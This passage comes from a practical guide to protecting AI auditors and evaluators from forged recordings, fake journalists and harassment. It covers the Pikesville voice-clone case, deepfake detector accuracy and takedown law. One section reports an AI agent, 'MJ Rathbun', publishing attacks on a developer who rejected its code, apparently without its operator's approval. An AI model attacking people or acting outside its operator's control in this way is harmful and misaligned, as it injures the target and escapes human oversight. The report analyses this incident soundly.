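Drawing up the list should take an afternoon, and updating it about an hour twice a year. The greatest danger is leaving something out, because readers may assume that a forgotten contract was omitted on purpose. A colleague can check the list against old CVs and conference biographies, which an attacker would also read. Disclosure is not always enough, however. An evaluator who owns shares in a rival of the company she is assessing should sell them or hand the assessment to someone else.

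### Checking unknown reporters and publicists

An unknown correspondent may be trying to obtain a damaging quotation or learn what an unpublished report contains. The table lists warning signs that Johnston and Harrison Dupré noticed in the "Michael Chen" email, sent on behalf of Acutus, and in a pitch for a wellness app from "June Barton", one of the Movchan Agency's invented publicists. It also gives innocent explanations, because none of the signs is proof.

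| Warning sign | Case | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A search for the sender's name finds no link to the publication | Chen | A new or freelance reporter |
| The message comes from a generic address that any employee could use | Chen | A small outlet with a shared inbox |
| The publication names no editors or owners | Chen | Staff in danger from a repressive government |
| The sender offers only written questions | Chen | A tight deadline or a distant time zone |
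| The sender's web domain redirects to a different company | Barton | A recent merger or change of name |
| The profile picture is AI-made | Barton | Someone who prefers not to show their face |

Barton's picture carried the watermark of a website that offers AI-generated faces, but the watermark was visible only when Harrison Dupré opened the image in a new tab. A more careful impostor would have cropped it out. Anyone who can invent a publicist, complete with a photo, can also invent a masthead, the list of a publication's staff, so the reader who commented on Johnston's article was too optimistic in thinking that looking for one would have prevented any harm from Acutus.

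It is safer to contact the organisation through details found independently, for example by telephoning a newspaper's main number. The overseer should ask whether the named person works there, because a genuine business relationship can hide a fictitious employee, as it did for Movchan's clients. If the outlet is too obscure to have a reliable number, the overseer can ask for a video call and links to earlier work. Software can imitate a face on a live call, but that takes more effort than sending an email.

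These checks take perhaps ten minutes. They are most likely to fail when a message arrives an hour before a supposed deadline, or when an overseer becomes so suspicious that she ignores real journalists at small publications. Silence can also be damaging. Acutus reported that an adviser to John Sherman's non-profit "did not respond to repeated requests for comment". A one-line reply offering to answer once the reporter's identity is clear makes it harder for the reporter to claim this.

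### Signing official statements

An overseer's employer should keep one page on its own website that lists all its official accounts and holds a copy of every public statement. A journalist who sees a strange quotation can then look it up. The page costs almost nothing, but it is useful only if someone keeps it current.

A provenance record lets viewers check a file wherever they find it, as long as the record is still attached. The main standard is Content Credentials, which Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies set out to develop in 2021. Signing works in four steps:

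1. Software calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
2. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the camera model or the editing software.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have, and attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to a name.
4. The viewer's software uses the public key to check the signature, then calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

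If both checks succeed, the holder of the key signed that record and nobody has changed the contents since. The signature does not prove that the words in a video are true, and anyone who steals the key can sign a forgery.

Signing also does little to protect against forged recordings of private events. If an auditor signs all her official videos, viewers have some reason to doubt an unsigned announcement in her name. But nobody would expect a secret recording of a bribe to carry her signature, so a missing signature isn't evidence of forgery. Signed statements would not have helped the Slovak journalist Monika Tódová, because the forgery was presented as a private conversation.

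Even a genuine announcement can lose its record of origin. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight large platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

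Labelling had improved by March 2026, when the publication Indicator updated its earlier test. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. But Pinterest missed Google's, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta that Instagram recognised. AI companies write the information used for labelling in different formats, and most platforms read only some of them.

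Both tests used AI-made media, whereas an overseer needs viewers to see the record on a genuine video. A platform could read a record, add an "AI-generated" label and still delete the record, so better labelling may not help her. California passed a law in October 2025 to make large platforms show the information in these records prominently, which may help more. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, describes how an invisible watermark in the file, or a database that recognises the file's contents, can lead viewers back to a record that a platform has removed.

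Most oversight organisations need only sign final reports and important videos, keep the signed originals on their own website and link to them from every post. Anyone who needs to stay anonymous should check what a file's signing record reveals before sharing it.

### Agreeing on a support plan

Support is much harder to arrange once the abuse has begun. Rebekah Tromble, who interviewed dozens of professors about harassment, told Inside Higher Ed that the hardest part for almost everyone was that "they feel isolated, they feel alone". The project she was describing, the Researcher Support Consortium, advises universities to set up a form for reporting harassment and a standing support team with staff from IT, communications and other departments.

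Several other groups recommend much the same. CSDI (2025), a research centre at the University of British Columbia, also recommends a support team at each university. The New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Guidance for research organisations supporting researchers facing online harassment* (2025) recommends a single contact person who meets the researcher as soon as possible and makes a plan with them. Academica's *How universities can address online harassment* summarises a Canadian brief that lists seven kinds of support: physical safety, cybersecurity, mental health, communications, legal help, equity and inclusion, and human resources.

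Even an evaluation group with twelve employees can write down who will do what during an attack. One colleague should monitor the abuse and save copies, so that the target does not have to read it. The plan should name a lawyer and a therapist who have agreed to take calls, and someone who can approve spending outside working hours. It should also specify how much the organisation will pay, whether contractors are covered, and whether help continues after someone leaves. Small organisations may need their funders to share the cost. The GW Hatchet reports that the consortium asks funders to contribute to legal defence funds and to defend researchers publicly.

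The plan also has to specify who will speak publicly. Library Freedom Project's *Anti-doxxing and anti-harassment* (2025) advises institutions to prepare a statement of support and departmental procedures in advance. Auditors also need permission to speak, because confidentiality may prevent them from answering an accusation about their work. Before signing a contract with an AI company, an auditor can ask for a clause that lets her confirm what she was hired to do, who paid her and whether a quoted statement is genuine. With that clause she could answer a forgery within hours, and the company loses little by agreeing to it.

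Advisers differ on how much the target should decide. Tromble wants institutions to consult researchers about the response. The New Zealand Science Media Centre adds that some researchers may not think they need help, and that a risk assessment should determine when to require certain measures. An employer can reasonably require a security check after a death threat, but it should be much more reluctant to require an overseer to stop publishing, since that may be what the attacker wants.

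Newsrooms have comparable guidance from PEN America, which defends writers' freedom of expression, and the International Women's Media Foundation. It differs mainly because newsrooms and universities work differently. An editor has usually approved the story that provoked the abuse and can publish a reply the same day, as Tódová's newspaper did. At a university, the people who can help are spread across departments and may never have heard of the researcher, so much of the advice is about coordinating them. An AI evaluation group is often as small as a local newsroom but has less freedom to speak. It should respond as quickly as a newsroom and agree with its clients in advance on what it can say.

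Nobody appears to have tested whether organisations that follow any of this guidance keep more of their staff or suppress fewer findings. The advice is based mainly on interviews and experience. Groups in several countries recommend similar measures, which is somewhat reassuring, although they may have learned from one another.

A plan can also fail because nobody remembers it. An organisation can easily check this with a rehearsal. For example, on a Saturday morning, a manager could send staff an invented accusation, clearly marked as an exercise, and time how long they take to reach the lawyer, the spokesperson and the person who approves spending.

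## Establishing what is fake, who is responsible and whether the accusation is true

When someone accuses an overseer, the overseer's employer needs to know whether the material is authentic, who made and spread it, and whether the accusation is true. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In an invented example, an auditor has secretly taken a payment from a company she was assessing, and a colleague who knows this but has no proof fakes a recording in which she admits it. Showing that the recording is fake would not clear her of taking the payment. A genuine clip can also mislead. If an auditor says in a meeting that a failed test can stay out of the report "until we have repeated it", someone can make her sound corrupt without using AI by cutting off the last five words.

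Court cases and news coverage document one such investigation in detail, into a recording of a high school principal in Maryland. He did not oversee AI, but he had been looking into a subordinate's conduct when the subordinate attacked his reputation.

### The Pikesville recording

Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, had worked in Baltimore County's schools for 27 years when a recording less than a minute long spread across social media on 17 January 2024. In it, a voice like his complained about "ungrateful Black kids" and insulted the local Jewish community. The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that one version had nearly two million views within hours.

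The school system's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, responded the same day in *January 17, 2024, Community Update* (Rogers, 2024). She called the statements "deeply disturbing", said that the system could not yet confirm whether the recording was genuine, and announced an investigation. The system put Eiswert on paid leave. He received threats, and police guarded his house.

Detectives also interviewed Eiswert that day. He denied making the remarks, said he believed someone had used AI, and named the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, as the likely culprit, according to *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025). Eiswert had told Darien that his contract might not be renewed. He had also begun investigating a $1,916 payment that Darien had authorised to his own roommate for a coaching job. School officials said the roommate did not hold that job.

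Few people believed the denial. A reporter at The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, first heard the AI explanation when she asked Eiswert's union for comment. After she published it, many readers thought it was an excuse. They had some reason to, since a guilty principal could have said the same thing and benefited from the liar's dividend.

Two forensic experts later examined the recording for the police. The Banner reports that Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content, along with background noise added to make the recording more realistic. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found that someone had spliced several recordings together. *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI to clone principal’s voice* (Finley, 2024) reports that Farid had not confirmed that AI made the whole clip.

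Police arrested Darien in late April, more than three months after the recording appeared. A year later he entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, meaning he did not admit guilt but acknowledged that prosecutors could prove their case. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. Darien told the court that he took responsibility "for my part" and had never intended to harm anyone. In November 2026 a federal court sentenced him to two decades in prison for child sexual exploitation, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). That case was unrelated to the recording.

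In January 2025, Eiswert sued Darien, the school system and several of its staff. According to The Banner, he claimed that within 48 hours the union had given the system an expert analysis that found the recording "at a minimum, substantially altered". He alleged that the system did not conduct its own investigation and refused to correct the record. His lawyers said the system had also locked him out of his email, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*.

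The school system gave a different account. Rogers (2024) wrote in *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update* that the system had investigated immediately and had asked the police and outside experts for help because they had the skill to judge the recording. The Banner reports that the parties settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided which account was right. Eiswert now runs a middle school in the same county.

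The recording also harmed a second person. The speaker addresses someone called "Kathy", and listeners quickly concluded that this was the assistant principal, Kathryn Albert. She sued in June 2026, saying people had threatened her online and called for her resignation. According to The Banner, she claims the top search results for her name still refer to the clip.

### Checking the file

Investigators should save the original file before anyone deletes it. A copy downloaded from social media has often lost the data showing when and how someone made the file. The people who first received it should therefore keep the whole message, including the technical headers that record its route, and write down when it arrived. They should not edit the file or save it in another format. Calculating the file's hash lets investigators prove later that the file they examined is the one that was saved.

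The next step is to work back from the widely seen post to the first copy anyone sent or posted. Most people found the Pikesville clip through an Instagram account that follows local crime. But about half an hour before it first appeared on social media, someone emailed it to staff at the school from a Gmail account, with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". Police said one of the teachers forwarded it to the media and to a student she knew would spread it. Someone who studied only the Instagram post would have missed the email, which was the best early evidence of who made the clip.

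Comparing a suspicious recording with genuine ones by ear is unreliable, because a cloned voice is meant to sound like the real one. Alfie Malone, a postman and podcaster in Baltimore, compared the Pikesville clip with real recordings of Eiswert he found online before sharing it, and thought they sounded the same. Experts who spoke to The Banner in March 2024 listened for other signs, and noticed a flat tone, unusually clean background sound and a lack of consistent breathing. They also ran several detection techniques, which all pointed to a fake, but said they could not be completely certain.

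The accused person can help by listing any recordings of her that an attacker might have. Darien, for example, had uploaded a private conversation with Eiswert, recorded in Eiswert's office in 2023, to a voice-cloning website. If investigators find the recording that a forger used, they may be able to match parts of it to the fake. If the clip is a genuine extract, the full recording will show what whoever cut it left out.

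Calendars, travel bookings and witnesses are often more useful than the sound of a voice, because they can help establish where a person was even if the voice was cloned. According to Eiswert's lawsuit, Albert told detectives that she had not been present for any of the remarks. She had an obvious reason to say so, but investigators could ask her within hours and check her answer against other records. If a clip seems to record an auditor's telephone call with a company, investigators can look for the call in both parties' phone records.

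### What a detector's verdict is worth

Detection software is quick, but it makes too many mistakes to establish on its own whether something is fake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that detectors with 99% accuracy on an older laboratory collection were 68.2% accurate on real-world deepfakes. Laboratory collections mostly contain fakes made with old methods. Videos on social media also have subtitles, stickers and beauty filters, which can hide the traces detectors rely on.

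*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 genuine. The table shows the results for the five commercial services and three general-purpose AI models that the researchers simply asked for a verdict.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 |
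| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | 52% | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 21 of 21 |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult images, so a detector may do better on ordinary ones. The 21 genuine images were too few to measure false alarms well, because a service that wrongly flags 13% of genuine images would still get all 21 right about one time in twenty. Both studies tested pictures or video, so their figures do not apply to cloned voices, which forgers used against Eiswert and the Slovak journalist Monika Tódová.

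A useless detector can still have a high accuracy score. A program that called all of these 100 images fake would be 79% accurate. Developers also tend to report higher accuracy than independent tests find. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose developers claimed 89.2% accuracy, while a later independent test found 75%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% in an earlier test on deepfakes that circulated in 2024.

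The reliability of even a good detector's verdict depends on how common fakes are among the files it examines. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 files.

| | Half the files are fake | One file in ten is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Genuine files flagged | 25 | 45 |
| Chance that a flagged file is fake | 450 ÷ 475 = 95% | 90 ÷ 135 = 67% |
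| Fakes missed | 50 | 10 |
| Genuine files not flagged | 475 | 855 |
| Chance that an unflagged file is fake | 50 ÷ 525 = 10% | 10 ÷ 865 = 1% |

The same calculation is easier with odds. A flag is 18 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine file (90% ÷ 5%), so it multiplies the odds of forgery by 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, a 95% probability of forgery, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, or 67%.

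Nobody knows what share of recordings that accuse overseers are fake. An investigator therefore has to estimate the starting odds that a given one is fake from other evidence, such as an anonymous sender or a diary that puts the accused auditor in another city. This is a good reason to collect that evidence before running a detector. A second detector adds less than it seems to, because detectors trained on similar material tend to make the same mistakes.

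An employer that dismissed every flagged file would sometimes throw out real evidence of misconduct. In the example where one file in ten is fake, a third of the flagged files are genuine. A clean result can be just as misleading. If half the files are fake, and a service catches 30% of fakes and never flags a genuine file, 41% of the files it passes are still fake. A detector trained to find AI-made sound may also miss that someone has cut and rearranged a real recording.

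### Who made it and who spread it

The person who makes a forgery and the people who spread it may have very different degrees of responsibility. Malone shared the Pikesville clip because he believed it, and later said he would think twice before doing so again. Police did not charge the teacher who forwarded it. An employer that treats everyone who repeats a false claim as part of a campaign will accuse people who were deceived.

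Investigators can use motive to decide where to look first, but it is weak evidence of guilt. Eiswert suspected Darien on the first day and was right, but a principal may have disputes with several members of staff at once. The clip contained staff names and school jargon, which suggested that an insider had made it but not which one. Police had better evidence by the time they arrested Darien. They had linked the Gmail account to him and found that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools. They took nine months to unlock his phone, Segelbaum and Griffin report, so they found his searches for voice-cloning tools and his account on a cloning website only after the arrest.

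Sometimes no decisive evidence is ever found. After the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh for rejecting its code, Shambaugh set out three possible explanations, gave odds for each and listed the evidence.

He put the chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval at 75%. The code proposal, the attack and a later apology all came within one continuous 59-hour stretch of activity. The agent wrote posts of about 1,000 words, one after another, faster than a person could have researched and typed them. Unlike the posts, the operator's statement contained spelling mistakes and wandered from point to point.

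Shambaugh gave odds of 20% that the operator had ordered the attack or had seen and approved it. The operator was anonymous and could message the agent throughout the 59 hours. He gave odds of 5% that a human was posing as an AI. No agent was known to have made such an attack before. People also often pretend to be bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an early study attributed 54% of activity to humans.

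Listing the evidence this way lets a reader see which numbers are well supported. The speed of the posts is strong evidence that a human didn't write them, but an operator could have ordered the attack in one short message and the agent could have written it just as quickly. The case for 75% over 20% therefore rests more on the operator's word. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his claim that he didn't initiate the post or read it before publication. The agent's apology and the absence of further attacks support his claim a little, since someone who wanted to cause trouble might have continued.

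Schneier (2026) drew attention to the incident in *Malicious AI*, on his security blog. A reader there, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". Shambaugh acknowledges that he has no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub. A reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts for the agent to have acted alone.

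Feenberg is right that nobody has shown the agent acted alone. Shambaugh's odds allow for this, but they are one person's judgement. Someone who distrusted the operator could reasonably choose 50% and 45% for the first two explanations. A careful public statement would be that the agent probably acted without instructions, and that only complete logs from the operator could confirm it. Feenberg also argued that the human is responsible either way. All three explanations do involve a person who controlled the account and left the post online, so a target can ask for the post to be removed without knowing how autonomous the agent was.

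### A fair inquiry into the accusation

Whoever made the material, the auditor's employer still has to find out whether the accusation is true. The employer is badly placed to do this alone, because it may want to protect a colleague or end the dispute quickly. The company she was auditing has an even clearer interest in the result. The audit contract can name an outside investigator, such as a lawyer or retired judge who has worked for neither side, so that the two sides do not have to negotiate the choice during a crisis.

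The investigator needs a narrow question. Bank records and witnesses can help the investigator establish whether the auditor took money from a particular company between March and June, while an inquiry into her "integrity" could go on for years. The investigator also needs a deadline to keep the inquiry from dragging on. For example, the investigator might have to report on the file's authenticity within five working days and on the accusation within thirty, and explain any extension in writing. Two weeks after the Pikesville recording appeared, Baltimore County Public Schools' *January 30, 2024, Staff and Community Update* (2024) said that the investigation was continuing but gave no end date.

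The auditor should see the evidence against her and have time to answer it, with an adviser if she wants one. The investigator should also hear the accuser, and keep the accuser's name confidential if there is a risk of retaliation. The employer should publish the result at least as prominently as it announced the investigation, even if the accusation was true.

If every serious accusation led to suspension, an attacker could remove an auditor for the price of a voice-cloning subscription. But an auditor should step aside if she could destroy evidence or pressure witnesses. She should also step aside if evidence other than the suspect file, such as an unexplained bank transfer, supports the accusation and she is about to make a decision related to it.

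An accused evaluator can usually give up the affected task and keep the rest of her work. If the accusation concerns one company, a colleague can take over her assessment of that company. Her employer should keep her pay the same, state in writing that the reassignment implies no finding against her, and set a date to review the reassignment. If a regulator needs her report before the inquiry finishes, a second evaluator can check its main results so that the regulator's decision doesn't depend on her reputation.

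An overseer may also want leave for her own safety. Safety alone could have justified Eiswert's leave, given the threats and the police guard at his house, but protecting him did not require cutting off his email.

### Could these rules protect a corrupt overseer?

An organisation that has trained its staff to expect smears may mistake a true accusation for one. A corrupt auditor could call the evidence against her fake, and her colleagues could defend her and describe an honest critic as an attacker. This danger is serious because the organisation's leaders will usually know and like the auditor, and may know nothing about the accuser.

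Malone told the BBC he had believed the Pikesville clip because it fitted his own experience of racism as a black man in Baltimore. People with that experience had good reason to want a real investigation, and an immediate announcement that the principal was the victim of an attack would have looked like a cover-up. Until investigators establish that a file is forged, an employer should call it "the recording" and the claim "the accusation". It should call someone an attacker only if it has evidence of what that person did and knew.

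An accuser's motive is not a reason to dismiss the accusation either. The man Darien accused was investigating him, which looks damning in hindsight. But managers also investigate honest whistleblowers in retaliation, which gives them the same apparent motive. Anonymity is equally ambiguous, because a frightened employee and a forger can both have reasons to hide their names.

Proving that evidence is forged should not automatically end the inquiry. If a fake recording mentions a payment on a particular date, the investigator should still check that date. But the inquiry needs a limit, because otherwise anyone could keep an auditor under investigation by sending one forgery after another. If the fake is the only evidence for the claim and the relevant records don't support it, the investigator can close the case and reopen it if new evidence appears.

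If an accused auditor stays at work and turns out to be guilty, she may have several more weeks to do harm. Moving her off the affected assessment and having someone else check her results would prevent much of that harm. Suspending every accused auditor would prevent slightly more, but it would also punish the innocent ones and reward people who make false accusations.

### A better first 48 hours at Pikesville

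The school system could not have identified the forger in two days, but it could have handled the recording differently. Rogers's first statement called the remarks "deeply disturbing" before mentioning that the system could not confirm them. A better statement would have opened by saying that nobody had verified the recording, then added that the system would treat such remarks as serious misconduct if they were genuine. It could also have asked anyone who had received the file directly to keep the original message and contact investigators.

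On the same day, someone from outside the school could have interviewed each person who had received the email separately. Darien was one of them, because he had sent the clip to himself and two teachers. One of those teachers did not mention his role until police confronted her. The school system could also have preserved its network logs for the whole school, which would have protected the evidence of Darien's searches without treating him as guilty just because Eiswert had named him. Someone should have asked Albert whether the conversation had taken place, and offered her the same protection and support as Eiswert.

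If Eiswert's lawsuit is accurate, the school system had the union's expert analysis by the second day. It had good reason not to treat that analysis as final, because the union represented Eiswert. But it could have hired its own expert and told the public that one specialist had found signs of alteration, that a second was examining the file, and when it would report the result. Police might have objected to releasing some details, and the system said it was withholding information to protect the investigation. But stating the expert's general conclusion would probably have revealed little to the forger, who already knew the recording was fake.

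The public got no official confirmation that the recording was fake until police announced the arrest. There was evidence within days that it was fake, but the confirmation came only after police had also worked out who was responsible, which took months. An earlier statement would not have convinced everyone, since many readers had rejected the same explanation when it came from the union. But the school system had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for Eiswert, and it could have spoken while people were still deciding what to believe. In August, a woman who lived opposite the school talked to the BBC's reporter for several minutes as though the recording were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake.

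## Answering an attack, having false material removed and going to court

Once an employer has established that an accusation is false, it can reply publicly, keep quiet or let someone else speak. It can also try to have the material removed or sue whoever made it. The fastest removal routes cover little besides sexual images, and a lawsuit can take years, so most overseers will depend heavily on how well they reply.

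### Whether to reply

Press officers often avoid denying an obscure accusation for fear of spreading it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested part of this fear in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). Across three experiments, they found little sign that correcting an unfamiliar false claim made people more likely to believe it a week later than if they had never heard it. But the participants had no personal stake in the claims, unlike an official choosing between two auditors.

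Corrections should also describe the forgery in writing instead of showing it, because a video confession can sway even viewers who know it is fake, as it did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

A dramatic response can attract attention. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph that showed her house. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her own lawyers. In the month after the suit became known, more than 420,000 people visited the website that hosted it. Most of them presumably came because a celebrity was suing, and a two-line correction on an auditor's website would attract far less interest.

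An employer can use its list of people who must act on the overseer's findings to decide how to respond:

1. If anyone on the list has seen the accusation, or the attacker has probably sent it to them, the employer answers that person directly on the same day, however few others have seen it.
2. If a journalist is asking about the accusation, or a news outlet has published it, the employer also posts a short correction on its own website and sends everyone on the list a link.
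3. Otherwise, the employer saves a copy, asks a colleague to watch for further spread and says nothing in public.

Nobody has tested this rule, and the employer will often have to guess who has seen the accusation. An imminent decision is a good reason to speak earlier. If a regulator will rule on Friday, warning the official about an accusation she hasn't seen may create a little doubt. But if the accusation reaches her on Thursday night without an explanation, she could set the whole report aside.

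The reply should begin with what is true and point to evidence readers can check. Where possible, it should also offer another explanation for whatever the smear seemed to explain, because Spearing and colleagues suspect that false accusations persist when no other explanation is given. If a confidential draft did leak, for example, a reply that identifies how it leaked will probably work better than one that only denies that the auditor was responsible.

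A denial may be more convincing from someone who has no reason to defend the target than from the target, her employer or a body whose job is to defend her, such as the Pikesville principal's union. If an auditor is falsely accused of asking a company for money just after criticising it, the company's confirmation that she never asked would be credible. The same statement would be much less credible from a company that had received a favourable report.

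### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes online platforms remove intimate images that someone has published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-made ones. The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026 and works as follows:

1. The person shown, or someone she has authorised, sends the platform a signed written request. It must identify the image, give enough information to find it, state a good-faith belief that she did not consent, and include contact details.
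2. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of.
3. If the platform does not act, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which opened a complaints website on the day FTC (2026) announced the start of enforcement.

Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation (Hindi, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, 2026). The FTC enforces the duty, and the law gives victims no right to sue a platform that misses the deadline. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. It passed the Senate, but House leaders had not scheduled a vote by late November (YAC News, *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media*, 2026).

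A colleague or lawyer can file the requests, which may spare the target some distress. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images of themselves. Their paper, *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, found that platforms' reporting processes were "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". The interviews took place before the 48-hour duty applied.

Evidence about compliance since then is thin. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. It found some way to report sexual deepfakes on every one except Apple's App Store. Some were hard to find or use. Bluesky, for example, appeared to accept reports only from people with an account. Indicator did not test removals, and a platform with a good form could still ignore the reports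 it receives.

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X, then reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. US copyright law already gave platforms a strong legal reason to respond to complaints, while X's nudity policy was only its own rule. The 48-hour duty now gives nudity reports legal force too, so X may act faster, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. CTV News' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* reported that X said it had "zero tolerance" for such images when enforcement began. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include the new removal requests in their transparency reports, which would show outsiders how many they receive and grant.

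Some sites will probably never cooperate. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that apparently doesn't honour removal requests under copyright law or the new law, and has no formal removal process. The government has stronger tools against such sites than victims do. The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer software for making people in photographs appear undressed, and ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice has seized the domain names of websites accused of publishing AI-made intimate images.

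### Complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers much more material, because users can report anything that is illegal under EU or national law, including defamation. It requires platforms to decide on reports in a "timely" manner but sets no 48-hour deadline. An overseer first sends the platform a notice that gives the post's exact address and explains why the post is illegal. If the platform leaves the post up, she has at least six months to file a free internal complaint. She can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

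HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the whole sequence of remedies on posts that lawyers had first judged very likely illegal. HateAid's *Rights Without Reach* (2025) covered insults and defamation as well as incitement and banned symbols, and warned that its results were not representative. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) reports that platforms had removed only 57% of the posts even after HateAid had tried every available remedy. The success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. HateAid campaigns for stronger enforcement and chose the posts itself, but a platform's reviewer will rarely examine a complaint as carefully as HateAid's lawyers did.

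Other tests found similar problems with hate speech. In Latvia, researchers at the think tank Providus filed 21 reports as ordinary users and concluded that the complaints system did not work, according to Re:Baltica's *“No Violations Found.” Europe’s Digital Safety Law Fails When Users Report Content*. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* reports a Slovak monitoring group's figures. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess an ordinary user's notice. TikTok took half an hour, but nearly 80% of the content stayed up. When expert organisations used their specialised reporting channels, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content.

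Experts may choose clearer cases, so that gap could overstate how much their help matters. It is still large enough that an overseer should ask a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose notices platforms must prioritise under the DSA, to report the post for her. She should also cite the platform's own rules. *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* (Stieffatre) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. It is much easier for a reviewer to confirm that an account is impersonating someone than to decide whether an auditor took a bribe.

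According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe accepts cases about harmful content that a platform has left up as well as content it has removed. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not X.

### John Mearsheimer's deepfakes

The fast routes to removal usually do not cover non-sexual smears. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate pictures and video, so it would not have helped the Slovak journalist Monika Tódová or the principal in Pikesville, whose attackers used cloned voices. It also does not cover a deepfake of a clothed auditor accepting money. The experience of John Mearsheimer, a scholar of international relations at the University of Chicago, illustrates what the slower routes involve.

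Mearsheimer's office found 43 YouTube channels carrying deepfakes of him, according to a report by the news agency AFP, carried by eNCA as *Whack-a-mole* (2026). Some of the deepfakes appeared to show him commenting on disputes between the United States, China and Japan. His office said it could report a whole channel only if his name or picture appeared in the channel's title, description or avatar. Otherwise it had to file a separate request for every video, and the work required a dedicated employee. New channels kept appearing, some under misspelled names such as "Jhon Mearsheimer".

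After months of work, YouTube closed 41 of the 43 channels. By then many of the clips had drawn large audiences. YouTube told AFP that it enforced its policies "consistently".

That 95% success rate covers only the channels his office knew about. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es found 15 more in Spanish, with over 170,000 subscribers between them (*A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes*, 2026). Mearsheimer had not known the Spanish versions existed. Maldita.es reported one channel, and YouTube removed it soon afterwards. On these figures, YouTube had closed 42 of 58 known channels, or 72%. Some of the others had replaced their deepfakes with videos of village life in Pakistan while keeping their subscribers, which made the original offence harder to see.

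The people behind the Spanish channels seem to have wanted an audience they could later make money from, and there is no sign that they meant to discredit Mearsheimer. A smear campaign against an AI evaluator would probably involve fewer videos, because her face would attract fewer viewers. She would also have less help than Mearsheimer, who had a university office and press coverage and still described the effort to have the videos removed as "herculean". The economist Yanis Varoufakis gave up trying to get deepfakes of himself removed because new ones kept appearing.

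YouTube has since begun offering some public figures a tool that scans uploads for their faces. The technology site Techlicious reports that a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists can review the matches and request removal through a privacy complaint. A regulator might qualify as an official, but a private evaluator may not. Mearsheimer and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, another frequent target, decided to start their own channels so that viewers could find genuine videos. An oversight organisation can set up its own channel in an afternoon.

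### When an attacker files the complaint

Making it easier to have material removed also makes it easier for an attacker to get an overseer's work taken down. The Chinese operation that OpenAI investigated used forged documents and thousands of false complaints against its critics. An attacker could similarly claim that an evaluator's report infringes copyright or that her account is an impersonation.

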